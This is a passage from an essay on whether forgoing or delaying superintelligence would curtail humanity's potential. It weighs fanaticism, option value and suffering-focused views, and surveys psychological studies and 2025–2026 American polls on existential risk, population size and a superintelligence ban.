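Timidity is less sensible than it sounds because it would make our choices depend on remote events that we cannot affect, which is also an objection to an upper limit on value. Wilkinson finds that everyone who rejects fanaticism has this problem. Suppose we could have either a tiny chance of creating some happy lives or a trillion times that chance of creating a trillion times as many. Beckstead and Thomas show that on a timid theory, whether the second option is better can depend on how many people might exist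 in other galaxies, even though it seems obviously better.

Someone who believes that the value of good lives has an upper limit, but is not certain of it, may still have to be reckless. According to Beckstead and Thomas, anyone who handles moral uncertainty by maximising expected utility must be reckless if they give any credence to a reckless theory. *Against Anti-Fanaticism* suggests softening the dilemma by allowing people to have no settled preference between some sure things and some long shots.

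These arguments make fanaticism harder to dismiss, but they do not favour building superintelligence. If a tiny credence in a theory can decide what someone should do, that theory could be the view that no amount of happiness makes up for one life of torture. If that life counts as an infinite loss, it would outweigh even Bostrom's 10⁵² happy ones. A person who reasons this way could end up supporting a permanent ban on superintelligence because of a theory she considers almost certainly false.

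### Keeping the choice open

Bostrom has another argument from moral uncertainty that does not require a common scale. He thinks our present understanding of value may well be confused, and that we may not even be able to imagine the best futures yet. We should therefore preserve, and if possible improve, our ability to recognise what is valuable and steer towards it. The worth of keeping a choice open until we know more is called option value. Bostrom lists four things that future people would need in order to use their options well:

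- far more knowledge and better judgment than we have
- a greater ability to solve problems that require global coordination
- more powerful technology and more resources
- values that nobody has corrupted along the way, and that people have ideally improved.

Like the case for humility, this favours a delay that later generations can end. Building now could destroy their options or lock in our mistakes, and a ban they could never lift would stop them from creating a settled universe even if they concluded it would be wonderful.

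If waiting is possible, the overpowering argument also supports delay. In another case, Greaves and Ord suppose that humanity can expect to last a million years, and that people now alive could each give up 0.1% of their lifetime welfare to reduce the chance of extinction by one in 100,000. The total view favours this sacrifice 99 times as strongly as a person-affecting view opposes it. Someone with only a little credence in the total view could therefore have reason to wait for a safer launch, even if existing people would do slightly better with an earlier one.

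Bostrom compares humanity's situation to a rocket in mid-air. If the rocket burns just enough fuel to hover, it stays up longer but crashes when the fuel runs out, so he does not mean that humanity should simply stay where it is. A delay is useful only if people survive other dangers in the meantime and make progress, for instance on safety, coordination between states or moral philosophy.

### Whether later people would choose well

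The value of an option depends on who will exercise it. Suppose building superintelligence is equally likely to be worth 100 or minus 300, and a delay would reveal which. The loss is larger than the gain to reflect the possibility of vast suffering. Later people always build it if it is good, but they sometimes build it even if it is bad, because they do not care about the victims or cannot stop each other.

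| How often later people build in the bad case | Build now | Permanent ban | Reversible delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | −100 | 0 | +50 |
| One time in three | −100 | 0 | 0 |
| Always | −100 | 0 | −100 |

Waiting is better than building now unless later people would ignore everything they learned. It is better than a permanent ban only if later people would build in fewer than a third of the bad cases. The figures leave out deaths from disease and old age during the delay, which would be a reason to keep it short.

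Someone with suffering-focused values has reason to fear the lower rows. Three of Bostrom's four conditions would help people with bad values as much as people with good ones. A cruel or indifferent civilisation with excellent knowledge, coordination and technology could cause more suffering than a confused and divided one. The futures in which superintelligence leads to the most suffering are probably those whose leaders care least about suffering, so those leaders would be the least likely to change course.

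In a note, Bostrom says that humanity should ideally gain the means to end itself collectively, in the fairly unlikely case that people decide after long and careful deliberation that a quick end is preferable. He adds that these means would be a benefit only if people were already wise enough not to use them by mistake. His option value thus includes the option for humanity to end itself. But a civilisation spread across thousands of planets would find it very hard to agree to do so, and those who profited from the suffering would have strong reasons to refuse.

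A permanent ban does not fully protect against bad choices by later generations, because they would have to enforce it. If they are callous enough to build superintelligence after learning that it would cause vast suffering, they may also be callous enough to break a ban they inherited. The ban is safer only to the extent that it binds people who would otherwise choose badly, and a ban that strong would also bind people with good reasons to lift it.

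People who put suffering first also have to consider that they may be wrong about value. If they are, a ban that nobody can repeal could lose a great deal of value, whereas a delay would give others time to find the mistake. But they can reasonably ask for conditions on ending the delay, such as legal protection for digital minds, that would make the suffering they fear less likely.

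## What surveys show people value

Several arguments about forgoing superintelligence rely on claims about what most people think. Broome called the view that creating happy people is neutral our most common intuition, and Bostrom thinks most people would support preventing an existential catastrophe if they deliberated carefully. Psychologists and pollsters have tested some of these claims, though nearly all their participants live in the United States or Britain.

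### Parfit's comparison, repeated

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, gave a version of Parfit's comparison to 1,251 people in Britain, 855 in the United States and 196 Oxford students. Instead of Parfit's nuclear war that kills 99% of people, they used an unspecified catastrophe that kills 80%, so that recovery would seem more plausible. Participants first ranked no catastrophe, the 80% catastrophe and extinction from best to worst. Those who put them in that order then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying or between 80% and everyone dying.

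As Parfit expected, most people disagreed with him. Only 23% of the British participants and 19% of the Americans agreed that the step from 80% to everyone was greater. The researchers gave other participants altered versions of the question, and also tested 71 people who considered existential risk the most important cause. The table shows how many in each group agreed with Parfit.

| Version of the question | Britain | United States | Oxford students | Existential-risk group |
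|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| With a reminder about the long-term future | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Survivors go on to a long utopian future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

In the plain version, people seem to think mostly about the victims. When they consider the long-term future, more of them agree with Parfit, and a large majority do if that future is very good. (The American result for sterilisation could be due to chance.)

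This is good evidence that many people care about humanity's future once they think about it, but it gives little support to the curtailed-potential charge. In the utopian version, humanity recovers "to its original size" and lives for a very long time without war, crime or sadness. The description doesn't mention superintelligence, settling space or a larger population, so participants could have been picturing a long and happy history on Earth, and none of them had to compare that with 10⁵² lives across the universe. The utopian version also states that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, which may have swayed people who care more about those things than about future welfare.

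### Whether another happy person makes the world better

In *Population ethical intuitions* (2022), Caviola, Althaus and colleagues tested the intuition of neutrality. They asked 157 Americans to imagine a million people whose lives were neither good nor bad, and to rate how one extra person would change that world. On a scale from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), where 4 meant no difference, adding someone who lived in bliss scored 5.06 on average, and adding someone who lived in misery scored 3.08. So, on average, participants thought the happy person made the world better by about as much as the miserable person made it worse.

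A second study with 369 people had the same result, whether the new person joined an empty world or one with ten billion people. But the judgments were weaker in the full world, where bliss scored 4.74, compared with 5.64 in the empty one. Caviola and colleagues also report an earlier survey by the economist Spears, who asked people about a couple deciding whether to have another child. Nearly 75% thought the child's happiness and suffering would both be morally relevant, and only 15% thought that suffering alone would be.

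The neutrality that Broome describes may therefore be more common among philosophers than among other people. However, participants rated worlds and did not say what anyone had reason to do. Someone could agree that a blissful newcomer improves the world and still accept Frick's view that this gives us no reason to create her. The newcomer was also much happier than everyone else, so someone who cared only about average welfare would have approved of adding her.

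### Suffering against happiness

The same researchers divided 474 Americans into two groups. One group considered a world of 1,000 people, some of whom always feel as if they are falling in love and the rest as if they are being tortured. On average, this group said about 76% of the people would have to be happy for it to be better that this world exists, or about three happy people for each one in torment. The other group considered a world where everyone has the same mix of both feelings, and said on average that people would have to be happy about 75% of the time.

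Participants may have thought that torture is more intense than love. So in another study, the researchers described mild feelings to participants and told them that the good and bad ones were equally intense. The average among 278 participants, again in two groups, fell to about 61%. The most common answer was 51%, which gives happiness and suffering almost equal weight.

People seem to demand much more happiness relative to suffering when they imagine creating a world themselves. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering, another study by Caviola and colleagues found that people wanted roughly a hundred happy lives for each unhappy one before they would press a button to create a new world.

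In the earlier formula, these answers correspond to weights of about 3, 1.6 and 100. Even at a weight of 100, a future is bad overall only if more than about 1% of its experience is suffering. Most people therefore give suffering some extra weight, but far too little to make an almost entirely happy universe no better than an empty one.

In a small pilot study, by contrast, fourteen people considered pressing a button that would cause one person a minute of intense pain and give ten others a minute of equally intense pleasure. All of them refused, and all but one thought that no number of people feeling pleasure would justify pressing it. The scenario has the same weakness as Vinding's similar torture broadcast, since people may refuse because they would be harming someone to benefit others.

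### How many people are enough

Caviola and colleagues asked 402 people to choose between two civilisations, one with ten times the population of the other. Both would last for millions of years and have several Earth-like planets, with no shortages or overcrowding, and all their members would be equally happy. A score above 4 means that people preferred the larger civilisation.

| Number of people alive at one time | Average score if everyone is happy | Average score if everyone is unhappy (a separate group of 387) |
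|---|---|---|
| 1,000 or 10,000 | 5.12 | 3.04 |
| 1 million or 10 million | 4.33 | 2.56 |
| 1 billion or 10 billion | 3.71 | 2.32 |

Survey participants preferred a population of ten thousand happy people to one thousand, but slightly preferred one billion to ten billion. Half of them put the ideal size of a happy civilisation at 1.5 million or less. These answers fit Adams's threshold and the sufficiency view much better than the total view. If the participants are right, a plateau with eight billion people on Earth already has far more people than necessary, and populating the galaxy would add no value.

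But the figure of 1.5 million is hard to take literally. Some participants mentioned overcrowding in their comments even though the instructions had ruled it out, and the instructions left open whether other people existed elsewhere. People are also bad at responding to large numbers. In one well-known study, people would pay about the same to help 2,000 birds as to help 200,000. Insensitivity to large numbers can't be the whole explanation, because when everyone in the population was unhappy, participants became more opposed to the larger population as the numbers rose. They seem to think that adding unhappy people still makes things worse at sizes where adding happy people no longer makes things better.

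Reinstein, who summarised two expert evaluations of the paper, calls it a strong start that needs follow-up before anyone can be reasonably confident about what people in general believe. Most participants were Americans who were paid less than 50 cents to answer online.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, published the Statement on Superintelligence. The statement, quoted in the institute's newsletter, calls for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and control it, and the public strongly supports building it. The signatories include five Nobel laureates, Prince Harry and the conservative commentator Steve Bannon, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence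 ban*. The Center for AI Safety later counted more than 50,000 signatories.

Even someone who fully accepts the charge that forgoing superintelligence would curtail humanity's potential could sign this, because on Bostrom's reasoning a long delay would lose almost no value. The prohibition would mean forgoing superintelligence only if one of its conditions were never met.

The Future of Life Institute also released a poll of 2,000 American adults, which the firm Bryson Gillette conducted between 29 September and 5 October 2025. In *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), the institute stresses that 64% would either wait for proof that people can control superhuman AI safely or never build it. In the full report, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), 30% choose "never", which leaves 34% who would wait for proof.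 Another 16% would let companies develop it through normal business processes or as quickly as possible. So about half of American adults wanted superhuman AI built eventually, and fewer than a third wanted to forgo it.

Those who said "never" did not necessarily think that humanity would lose little. About two thirds of all respondents thought possible human extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, and someone who expects extinction can want a permanent ban even if they think the benefits would otherwise be great. Respondents also rated possible benefits as reasons to develop it.

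| Possible benefit of superhuman AI | Good reason to develop it | Bad reason |
|---|---|---|
| Solving all major scientific challenges | 67% | 14% |
| Creating abundance and eliminating scarcity | 66% | 13% |
| Ending disease, ageing and death | 58% | 22% |
| Exploring and colonising space | 56% | 19% |
| Expanding human capabilities and consciousness | 53% | 23% |

Most people therefore see something valuable in what superintelligence might provide, including a future in space. They are less enthusiastic about ending death than about curing diseases. When the same people considered "expert-level" AI, which would match skilled professionals, 83% called curing diseases a good reason to develop it and 8% called it a bad one. Some of them may agree with Williams or Nussbaum that a human life needs an end, but the two questions concerned different kinds of AI, so we can't tell how much of the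 gap reflects views about death.

### Polls from 2026

*The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports an online poll of 1,007 likely voters that the AI Policy Institute conducted in June. When the only choices were no regulation and a ban on systems more powerful than today's, voters preferred the ban by 63% to 17%. When the alternative was mandatory safety standards, 66% chose the standards and 21% chose the ban. The ban would have lasted only until research proved such systems safe. In the same poll, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. Both people who want a permanent ban and people eager for a safe superintelligence could agree with that statement.

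News organisations commissioned several more polls. The next table draws on CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) and the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). It also includes a Bryson Gillette survey reported in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026).

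| Poll | Americans surveyed | Result | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBS News and YouGov, September (CBS News) | 2,051 adults | Very few want to stop AI completely; people would rather slow it down | Stopping or slowing all AI |
| Reuters and Ipsos, September (The Straits Times) | 1,277 adults | 55% call slowing down good, 13% bad | The pace of AI |
| Politico and Public First, September (The Blaze) | 2,064 adults | 48% would pause, 31% would continue | A pause |
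| Associated Press and NORC, published in October (Los Angeles Times) | Adults | 64% say AI is developing too fast, 8% too slowly | The pace of AI |
| Bryson Gillette, September (Mousicos) | 1,000 registered voters | 58% oppose companies building superintelligent AI | Superintelligence, with no distinction between now and ever |

The news organisations were not promoting a petition, and their results also show that Americans want AI to slow down, so the Future of Life Institute's sponsorship probably doesn't explain the caution in its poll. But only that poll measures how many people never want superhuman AI, and it predates the accidents and warnings of 2026. The share may have grown since. Fear of extinction is common, with 73% of Americans concerned about AI as a threat to human survival, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

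To find out whether people think humanity would lose much by forgoing superintelligence, a pollster would have to ask whether they would still prefer that nobody ever built it if it were safe and everyone shared its benefits. None of these results measures that preference. People who want to delay superintelligence until it is safe may still think humanity would lose much by never building it.

### Preferences, consent and truth

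These findings matter most for arguments that appeal to what people want. Häggström thinks developers need the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they take a deadly risk. The American polls suggest that developers don't have this consent in the country where many of the leading companies are based. But Americans are only about 4% of humanity, and few of them have studied the subject closely. The same polls offer little support for a permanent ban on superintelligence, since most people have not asked for one.

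The results of Caviola and colleagues weaken any defence of neutrality that relies on nearly everyone sharing it. They do not affect Frick's argument, which starts from a claim about why welfare matters. In *Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism*, Caviola and Greene ask whether a clash between utilitarianism and our intuitions is a problem for the theory or for the intuitions. A survey can show that the two clash, but we need further arguments to decide which to give up.

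Reflection seems to favour the total view. Participants who did better on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to agree with Parfit about extinction, and Caviola and colleagues found that prompting people to reflect strengthened their preference for the population with more total welfare. This is some evidence that people's first reactions contain mistakes. However, the test of reflective thinking uses short puzzles in which the obvious answer is wrong. People who are good at them may simply be more comfortable with calculation, which is how the total view settles ethical questions.

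Surveys can't establish which axiology is true. Large majorities have been wrong about morality before, and the repugnant conclusion would be no easier to accept if most people endorsed the total view. Deferring to the public would also be difficult, because the responses don't clearly fit one theory. Participants in these studies valued a new happy life as much as they regretted a miserable one, but wanted more happiness than suffering in a whole population. They preferred larger happy populations only up to a point. In another study, participants preferred adding suffering people to a miserable world if this raised average welfare.
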